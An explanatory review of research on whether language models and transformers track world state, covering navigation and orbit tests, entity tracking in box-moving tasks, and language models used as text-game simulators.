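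In a hypothetical game, a house has three rooms, one above the other: an attic, a kitchen and a cellar. The attic and the kitchen each have a hatch in the floor. The player starts in the attic and can "drop" through a hatch or "wait", but can't go back up.

| Actions so far | Room | Is "drop" possible? | Is "drop, drop" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | Attic | Yes | Yes |
| drop | Kitchen | Yes | No |
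| drop, wait | Kitchen | Yes | No |
| wait, drop | Kitchen | Yes | No |
| drop, drop | Cellar | No | No |

A model that always predicts "wait" never makes an illegal prediction in this house, even though it tracks nothing. Vafa and colleagues give a larger example based on Connect 4, with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each. Players drop discs into the columns until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the grid, but it picks a legal column in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. A model has recovered the automaton if its list of legal next moves is right after every possible history, but it may have recovered almost nothing if the list is only nearly always right.

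The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata, suggests a better test. In an automaton with no redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The attic and the kitchen allow the same next actions, so telling them apart requires looking two steps ahead, where "drop, drop" is possible only from the attic.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

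- **Compression** compares two histories that lead to the same state, such as "drop, wait" and "wait, drop". The model should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows another "drop" after one but not the other, it is treating one kitchen as two different places, and it scores 0 for the pair.
- **Distinction** compares histories that lead to different states, such as "wait" and "drop". Some continuations are possible after the first but not the second, and "drop, drop" is the shortest. Recall is the share of these that the model correctly allows after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes between the two histories that are real.

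A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. One that gives "drop" and "wait" equal probability everywhere gets a perfect compression score, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a new place would do well on distinction but poorly on compression. Language models give nearly every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if each of its tokens gets more than 1%.

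### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from the shortest routes between intersections. Another learned from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

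All three gave valid routes between new pairs of intersections at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the first model were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. The new tests gave a very different picture:

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predicted turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
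| Probe finds the right intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

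To create a detour, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, and the model had to continue from there. The shortest-route model's training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of routes. The share of invalid routes rose by nearly that much, from 1% to 31%, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

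The model trained on random walks coped well with detours until they were very frequent. Popular accounts have simplified this experiment. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes it as closing 1% of the streets and says that detours made all the navigation models fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could, adding a false one only when a generated route required it. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's own mistakes, and drew a map from those. It was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes don't account for the model's map.

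One objection is that a model trained on shortest routes should give very little probability to a legal but roundabout turn, and the distinction test would then count that turn as one the model treats as impossible. Balogh and Jelasity make a similar point about chess, where ordinary training doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones. The objection is weaker against the compression results, because the best way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there, and it doesn't explain the detour results.

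The training data made a large difference. Random walks cover more of the map because they include turns that drivers would normally avoid. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both tests. A network trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Balogh and Jelasity's chess models failed often even after training on random games.

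### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model with a good representation of a world should be able to use it for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this by giving a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and looking at how it generalises. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't use a classifier to read activations. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others.

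In the three-room house, a researcher might label each room "red" or "blue" at random, show the network a few histories with their labels, and ask it to label the rest. A network that generalises from rooms will give "drop, wait" and "wait, drop" the same label. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings. One score is how often histories that lead to the same room get the same label, and the other is how often histories that lead to different rooms get different labels.

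The main experiment used planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated positions from ten million solar systems, and it predicted future positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.) They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When software searched for a formula that fitted them, it found nonsense such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure found Newton's law all five times when a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions. The new task was therefore possible with the data provided.

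In Othello, the networks often treated different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. A network trained to predict the next move may keep only the parts of the state it needs for that prediction. A model writing a story could similarly keep track of a key while characters are looking for it and lose track of it when they stop.

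These results are less negative than they look, because a network can represent the board without generalising from it first. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, but they trained the probes on around 100,000 games, whereas the inductive bias test used only 100 examples at a time. Previous training on Othello also helped with new questions about the board. A transformer with this training was 96% accurate at predicting whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for one without it.

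In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the orbit result. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned only roughly how the tokens were arranged in space, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, and added small random errors during training so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes.

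What the new network learned depended on how many previous positions it was given. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is close to Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came before Newton explained them. With only the last two positions, the activations encoded the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because together they give the planet's location and velocity. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

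A transformer can therefore learn quantities from Newton's physics under the right conditions, and a network that fails a test for one world model may have learned a different one. The evidence comes only from linear probes on a simpler dataset, with a single planet and constant gravitational strength. The remedy also has no obvious equivalent for fiction, because the last two sentences of a story rarely mention everything that still matters, whereas a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next.

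### What carries over to general language models

Othello-GPT is good evidence that training a network to predict the next token can produce a representation of state that the network uses. It doesn't show that a general language model does the same for a house in a story. Othello-GPT was trained on millions of complete move lists from one small world with fixed rules, whereas a general model learns from text about many worlds, in which writers leave out most of what happens. *MetaOthello* (2026) addresses part of this difference by introducing a family of Othello-like games with different rules, which researchers can use to study how one transformer handles several worlds.

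The error rates come from particular small networks, so they are weak evidence of how often a chat model will lose track of a key. The tests are more useful, because they show that a system can give legal answers almost every time without tracking the state well. Ordinary fiction resembles championship games and shortest routes in that characters mostly do sensible things, so the training data contains few examples of what happens when they don't.

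In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all seven learned the layout of the board. This extends the result to larger networks, but only to ones trained on the game.

A few experiments have tested general models without such training. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53. In the 2025 paper, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without being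 told what the values represented. Most of their estimates of the remaining values were poor. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in both papers.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on chess. The researchers gave it the moves of 10,000 real games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write out the board. A board missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but makes no sense as a chess position, so counting correct squares can be misleading. They instead generated random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's board and checked how many were also legal on the real one. The share fell from about 60% for the shortest games to 1.5% for the longest, yet the chance of a legal next move stayed close to 100%. The taxi experiment showed the same gap between legality and tracking. Different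 instructions, or room to reason step by step, might have changed the results considerably.

Newer chess benchmarks differ in whether they test state tracking. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million games to test whether networks can work out the exact board from the moves, and includes games of random legal play to separate knowledge of the rules from familiarity with human habits. *Game Arena* (2026), in which general language models play chess, gives them the full current position on every turn, so a model can play well without keeping track of earlier moves.

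## How do language models keep track of objects in a text?

Entity tracking means working out the current condition or place of each thing mentioned in a text after a series of changes. Researchers test it with texts such as stories about people moving things between containers. These stories use ordinary sentences, but a short program can still compute where everything is at each point.

### From beakers to boxes

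An early test was bAbI, a set of short reading tasks from 2015. Its first three tasks involved tracking the location of a single entity through a paragraph, according to *Reasoning about Actions and State Changes by Injecting Commonsense Knowledge* (2018).

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the language models BART and T5 internally represent the state of several objects at once. In one of their datasets, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe read a beaker's final contents correctly about 75% of the time.

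Li and colleagues also edited the models' activations. They used two texts, one that ended by draining the first beaker and another that ended by draining the second. They copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first text, so that both beakers should count as empty, a situation neither text described. T5 then wrote instructions that suited two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with at most 38% without the edit. For BART the figures were 58% and 20%.

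*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reanalyzes the probe result and makes it look much weaker. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so in 63% of cases the probed beaker still had its original contents. In another 25% it had ended up empty, which can be read from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in only 3.1% of the rest. The editing experiment also used drained beakers, so it doesn't show that the models could follow a longer chain of changes.

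BART and T5 also process text differently from today's chat models. The part of the network that Li and colleagues probed attends to text both before and after each word, so its activations for "the second beaker" can reflect an instruction that comes later. In a chat model, attention only reaches backwards, so the activations for "the apple is in Box 0" don't change if the apple later moves. The model has to record the move at a later word or work out the apple's location when it is needed.

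Kim and Schuster designed a stricter test using program-generated text. Each text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then a series of operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. They excluded operations that empty a whole box, because a model could then ignore all earlier changes to that box. After each operation, the model has to name exactly the objects in each box. Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing among the objects mentioned together with the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still named the contents correctly more than 25% of the time.

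GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of computer code, unlike the models that failed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested whether this was the reason by comparing pairs of models that differed mainly in extra training on code. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens. The extra code clearly helped the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but made little difference at 7 billion. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help, although some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller. Code may help because predicting the next line of a program often requires knowing the current value of a variable.

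### Short stories in place of boxes

The boxes task is monotonous, and most people would need pen and paper for it. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about tidying a room instead. In one, Emma puts a photo in a basket, moves a pen from a box to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it in the basket. The study gave 48 people 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

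People named an object's location correctly 75% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on stories with three objects, and how recently the story had mentioned the object didn't explain the drop. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. Their accuracy stayed within three percentage points when Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words or unlikely things such as a volcano, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually go.

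They also report that Pythia, an older model, reached human level with only 410 million parameters. This finding is less secure because the small models only had to give a correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one. In several of the published examples, the incorrect continuation takes the object from a container the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it without following any of the moves. Pythia's training data also included code, so the result doesn't show that models can learn entity tracking from prose alone.

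### How a model marks what belongs together

A text that mentions two people and two countries contains four names, and a model has to connect each person to the right country. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do it by adding the same abstract marker, a binding ID, to the activations for both members of a pair. If e is a person and a is a country in pair number k, the activations are approximately

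Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the person and the country. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) mark only that they belong to pair k, so they don't depend on which person or country is in it. When the model is asked about Bob, it looks for the country marked as belonging to the same pair.

If this is right, exchanging the markers should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt used texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the average difference between the markers for the two pairs, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. This reduced the accuracy of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they exchanged the people's markers as well, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned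 to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt found the markers in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. For one question-answering task, however, models used a different mechanism.

### How attention finds the object

Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. A head at token t computes a query vector q(t) and compares it with a key vector k(s) at each earlier token s:

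weight(t, s) = softmax(q(t) · k(s) / √d)

Here, d is the dimension of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match its query.

Suppose a text describes the contents of seven boxes, says that the peach is in Box 1, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Prakash and colleagues traced how a model finds "peach" in such texts. Four groups of heads pass information along:

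1. In the early layers, heads at the "1" in the description read the phrase around it and record where the peach comes in the order of the boxes, here second.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the "1" in the question attend to the earlier "1" and copy this position.
3. Heads at the final word, "the", copy the position from the "1" in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the final word use the position to attend to "peach" and raise its probability.

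In 2025 Prakash and colleagues named this pattern look-back. The position stored in the description works as an address, and the copy at the end of the text is a pointer to that address. The model uses the pointer to retrieve the payload, "peach", from the original description, so it doesn't need to carry the word forward through every sentence.

Position alone isn't always reliable, though. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified two other kinds of pointer. They gave a model a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. In a second text, Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and the question was about Ann. They then copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer shows what the activations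 contained:

| What the copied pointer refers to | New answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | Jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The models used all three kinds of pointer. With 20 pairs in the list, position determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the positional pointer became blurred and often pointed to a neighbouring pair, and the other two kinds partly made up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. A model reading a scene with a large cast might therefore be most likely to confuse characters introduced one after another in the middle.

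### One box at a time

Nothing changes place in these binding experiments. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied what happens when objects move. Their example uses seven boxes, and the operations affect three of them:

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
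| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The text then ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

A model could reach the right answer in two ways. It could update the state as it reads, so that by the end of the last operation it already represents the contents of every box. Or it could wait until the question arrives and then work out the contents of Box 1 from the earlier sentences.

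To distinguish between them, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". One set of 100 probes, one for each possible object, predicted which of the seven boxes the object was in, if any. A second set of 100 predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set was right less than 30% of the time about objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. The second set reached nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. A third set easily detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

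At this "the", the model has no obvious use for the contents of the other boxes. A probe at the full stop after the last operation is a fairer test because the model hasn't read the question yet, but the results there were no better. Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers inside each operation for a running record of each box's contents. If the model updates Box 1 when it reads about the watch, the activations there should encode both the peach and the watch. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the final "the", the corresponding figures were 63% and 57%, so the probes recovered even the queried box's contents only partially.

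Once the model has the question, it seems to gather the relevant sentences in parallel rather than process the changes in order. If early layers worked out the first change to Box 1 and later layers the next, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers. Instead, the old and new contents were most readable at about the same depth. Transformers are capable of combining changes layer by layer, since small networks that other researchers trained on shuffling puzzles did so.

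Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by editing activations. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model is asked what R contains. It could rewrite the bindings for both boxes after the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and, when asked about R, follow the marker for S to find the sock.

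Oh and Demberg tested how four Gemma and Llama models track the contents of three boxes after a swap. They copied activations from a text with a different arrangement, first at the full stop after the swap. If the model had already worked out the new contents of every box, this should have changed its answers about all three, but it mainly affected one. Copying at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes, though this is less informative because the answer forms there anyway. Oh and Demberg conclude that some information about the swap is available before the question, but that the model mostly applies it afterwards. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of 38.

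### The remove tag

A model that assembles the answer at the end must still handle each kind of operation, of which "put" was the simplest. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B binds a newly added object to its box much as it binds objects in the opening description, although partly with different heads. The two processes can compete. In texts with a single "put" operation, the model often named either the original objects or the new one, but rarely both.

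"Remove" is harder because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text mentions twice. Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a sentence that removed an object. Adding the sentence lowered the object relative to the other objects in the model's ranking of likely next words. The object also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question wasn't about.

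Tang and colleagues then trained probes to classify every combination of an object and a box as "exists", "removed" or "does not exist". In the sentence about removing the jar from Box 2, the probes could detect "removed" both at the word "jar" and at the number 2. The model could later use either one as a tag. To find out which one it used, the researchers erased the tag from the activations and let the model continue.

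Erasing the removal tag at the word "jar" in an early layer often made the model name the jar again, while erasing it at the box number had almost no effect. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object alone. It marks the jar as removed but doesn't specify that it was removed from Box 2.

Information about the specific box was present at the box number, but it became harder to read with probes as the text went on, and the model seemed to make little use of it. "Move" worked like a combination of the other two operations. The object received a remove tag, and its new box received a tag indicating that the object exists there.

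The original boxes task could not reveal this shortcut. Each object in it appears in only one box, so an object removed from its box is no longer in any box, and ignoring the box number doesn't reduce a model's accuracy. The shortcut is also not specific to models trained on code. Objects removed from unrelated boxes also dropped in ranking in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, though not clearly in Llama 2 7B.

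### Three failures that the tag predicts

If a model treats a removed object as gone from every box, it should make mistakes whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations.

In the first case, the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, where it has never been. Box 3 should still contain the hat, but a tag on "hat" makes the model less likely to say that any box contains it, including Box 3.

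In the second, Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The pill in Box 0 is removed. The right answer for Box 3 is the jar and the pill, but the tag suppresses the word "pill" and leaves only the jar.

In the third case, the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The model has to let the later operation override the tag.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag restored it in the texts where this had happened:

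| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The editing results are stronger evidence than the error rates, because models leave out objects for other reasons too. Erasing the tag brings the pill back in nearly three quarters of cases, so the tag had probably suppressed it. These results are for whichever single layer worked best, so they show what is possible rather than what a fixed repair would achieve.

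The first situation is also more open to interpretation than the other two. A person who reads "remove the hat from Box 0" when the only hat is in Box 3 might assume that the writer got the number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. Some of the 84% could reflect the same assumption.

The two models differ most clearly on texts that put an object back. Llama-3.1-70B failed in only 1% of these texts, or about three, so its 50% repair rate is almost meaningless. The larger model may still tag the peach as removed, but it can evidently take account of a later sentence that puts it back. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag worked only 24% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also get the order of the operations right, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that.

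The second and third situations are common in fiction. Characters put down lamps and pick them up again, and two people in the same scene may each carry a letter.

### How far these findings reach

CodeLlama-13B was bad at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it named the exact contents of a box between 1% and 23% of the time, depending on how often the box had changed. Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% after one change and 57% after seven, but the probe experiments used prompts without examples. If a model fails at the task, a probe may find no record of the whole world because the model has not kept track of it. Models that succeed may work differently. For the comparison between layers, Tang and colleagues used only texts that the model had answered correctly, which partly deals with this problem.

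A linear probe can also miss information stored in an unexpected form, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. A language model might encode the contents of all the boxes in a way that these probes were not designed to read, or spread them over many tokens. The search for running totals inside each operation covered only the last layer, which may mostly serve to predict the next word. Oh and Demberg's experiments support the same conclusion without these probes, but they mainly covered a single swap between three boxes, with a few checks on longer texts.

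Language models may track state considerably better when they write out intermediate steps. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested models on three state-tracking tasks in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they reasoned step by step in writing. Earlier models understood the tasks and began well, but often failed after a certain number of steps.

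Look-back helps explain why models track objects better when they write out their reasoning. If a model writes "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch" after an operation, it can later retrieve the contents from that line and apply only the next operation, without gathering every earlier sentence about the box. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that written reasoning divides the text into shorter stretches over which the tags have to last. The three failures they report are therefore evidence about open models from 2023 and 2024 that answer immediately. They don't show how often a current model makes the same mistakes when it reasons first.

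Real text also describes changes less explicitly than the boxes task does. The *PragWorld* benchmark (2025) tests whether models can update the state of a small world during a two-person conversation in which some of the meaning is only implied. It includes small edits to the conversation that change what is true, so a model can't rely on the general topic to answer.

These results don't show that a model must keep a complete, updated list of facts to be consistent. A program could accurately report the contents of Box 1 by recomputing them from the whole text each time. But it would need a cue to look them up, and in these experiments the final words always named the box. The cues in a story are less explicit. If Tom reaches for the cellar door, the words "cellar door" may direct attention back to the sentence in which Mara locked it. If the next scene opens with Tom among the wine racks,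 the model has to connect the racks to the cellar and the cellar to the lock to detect that he has no way in.

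## Can a language model simulate the world of a text game?

In the box tests, the text describes the effect of every action, and the model only has to work out where things end up. A text world simulator predicts the game program's reply to each command, so it has to work out the effects itself and recognise commands the program would reject. Playing the game is a different task because the program tracks the state for the player.

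### Changes that happen anyway

Suppose a kettle of water is on a lit stove in Mara's kitchen and the player types "open the window". The command opens the window. The water also gets hotter, as it would have if the player had typed "wait".

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict both kinds of change. They split each step of a game into two functions:

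s′ = F_act(c, s_t, a_t)

s_{t+1} = F_env(c, s′)

Here c is a text that explains the game, and s′ is the state after the action takes effect but before anything else happens. In the kitchen, F_act accounts for the window opening and F_env for the water heating. A third function predicts the score and whether the game is over.

Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 small games about science and everyday tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, credits it with introducing this kind of evaluation. The model receives the complete current state as a structured list of objects and properties, so it only has to predict what happens next, without keeping track of earlier events.

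The table shows GPT-4's best results on a sample of 2,954 transitions, across several prompts and output formats:

| | Something changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Changes that happen anyway | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 was much better at predicting the effects of actions than at predicting background changes. The score for both together can exceed the score for background changes alone because many steps that change something involve no background change.

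Without the rules in its prompt, GPT-4's best score on background changes fell from 49.7% to 24.4%. Rules that a language model wrote from the game's code worked about as well as rules written by a human expert.

GPT-4 predicted most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic (such as temperature), common sense (such as the focus of a camera) or scientific knowledge. When it had to predict the effects of an action and background changes together, it often failed to update background values that it could predict correctly when predicting background changes alone. In Mara's kitchen, it would record that the window was open but leave the state of the water unchanged.

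Four of the paper's authors did the same task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and averaged 80% against GPT-4's 49%. The comparison favours the people because they helped design the test and faced only games GPT-4 found hard.

Wang and colleagues warn that errors accumulate. At 59.9% accuracy per step, a model would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time (0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). This assumes that every step changes something and that one mistake ruins the run. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later tests have continued to cover background changes and accumulating errors.

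### Training a simulator for one environment

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, SciWorld of simple laboratory experiments, and TextWorld of generated text adventures. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench returns the output of software tools. A language model simulates each environment by reading the earlier actions and replies, then predicting the next reply and whether the task has succeeded. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real reply exactly.

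They tried seven commercial models, with no examples and with three examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned two small open models, which means training them further on recordings from these environments. The table shows two of the commercial models and one of the fine-tuned ones:

| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
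|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35.1% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 13.1% | 49.4% | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 9.2% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 46.1% | 65.9% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Fine-tuning made a model with 7 billion parameters far more accurate than the best commercial models of 2025. For four of the environments, the training data came from recordings of GPT-4o acting in them, with 40,000 runs each for ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 for WebShop. The data for StableToolBench was a public dataset of 160,000 single exchanges. About 20,000 runs were enough for the three game-like environments, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters captured most of their behaviour. The ALFWorld simulator also worked in layouts and room types that were not in its training data.

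The commercial models' low scores without examples probably understate how well they can predict what happens in a game. Adding three examples raised GPT-5's TextWorld score from 9% to 44%. It can't have learned much about how keys and doors behave from three examples, so much of the gain must have come from seeing how the program words its replies. The measure counts "You pick up the key" as wrong if the program would have printed "You take the key".

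For the same reason, Li and colleagues call exact match a lower bound on TextWorld accuracy. The simulator also had less information in TextWorld than in the other games. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, it received a full description of the starting state, including things the player couldn't see, such as the contents of every closed cupboard. TextWorld doesn't provide such a description, so the simulator had to guess what was in each new room the player entered. The 99.9% for ALFWorld therefore shows that a fine-tuned model can update a world it already knows in full, but not that it could work out the world from what the player has seen.

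### Replaying simulated games in the real environment

To find out whether errors accumulate, Li and colleagues had agents play whole games inside the fine-tuned simulators. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment. A simulated win counts for little if the actions behind it fail there. This is how GPT-4o-mini did in TextWorld:

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Playing in the real game | 97.4% |
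| Playing in the simulator | 100% |
| Replaying the simulator actions in the real game | 69.4% |

The consistency ratio is the replay figure divided by the success rate in the real game, here 69.4 / 97.4 = 0.71. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated game, but nearly a third of its winning move sequences failed when replayed in the real game. The ratio can exceed 1 if an agent finds better moves in the simulator than in the real game.

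With the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. By exact match, however, WebShop scored higher than TextWorld. In TextWorld, 92% of the replayed runs succeeded, so most of the simulator's inexact predictions evidently did no harm. If every inexact prediction had ruined a run, the simulator would have gotten through ten steps only about 3% of the time (0.706¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

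WebShop is harder because each search can return a different set of products, and a model can't infer what a shop has in stock. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, apparently because the simulator had learned how the shop works but lacked its catalogue.

The ratio also depended on which agent was playing. It was often below 0.7 for GPT-4o-mini and usually much higher for stronger agents, whose behaviour was closer to the GPT-4o recordings. Weaker agents take more actions that make no sense for the task, and such actions were rarer in the simulator's training data. Training on a mixture of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81. Human players also type unexpected things, so a simulator trained only on sensible play may perform worse for them than these averages suggest.

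Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond State Consistency* that the ratio compares only two totals, so it can be high even when the successes come from different tasks. The agent Qwen3-8B bought the right product in 29 of 200 real WebShop tasks, and its replayed actions succeeded in 24, for a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks succeeded both ways. The other 14 replay successes came from tasks that the agent had failed in the real shop.

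They also found that the TextWorld simulator was too easy. A very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, won none of 200 real games but 85 simulated ones. A much stronger agent, Qwen3-32B, won 97% of the real games and all of the simulated ones, but only 49% of its simulated wins were still wins when replayed. Such a simulator may be letting the player do things the real game would block, such as walking through a locked door.

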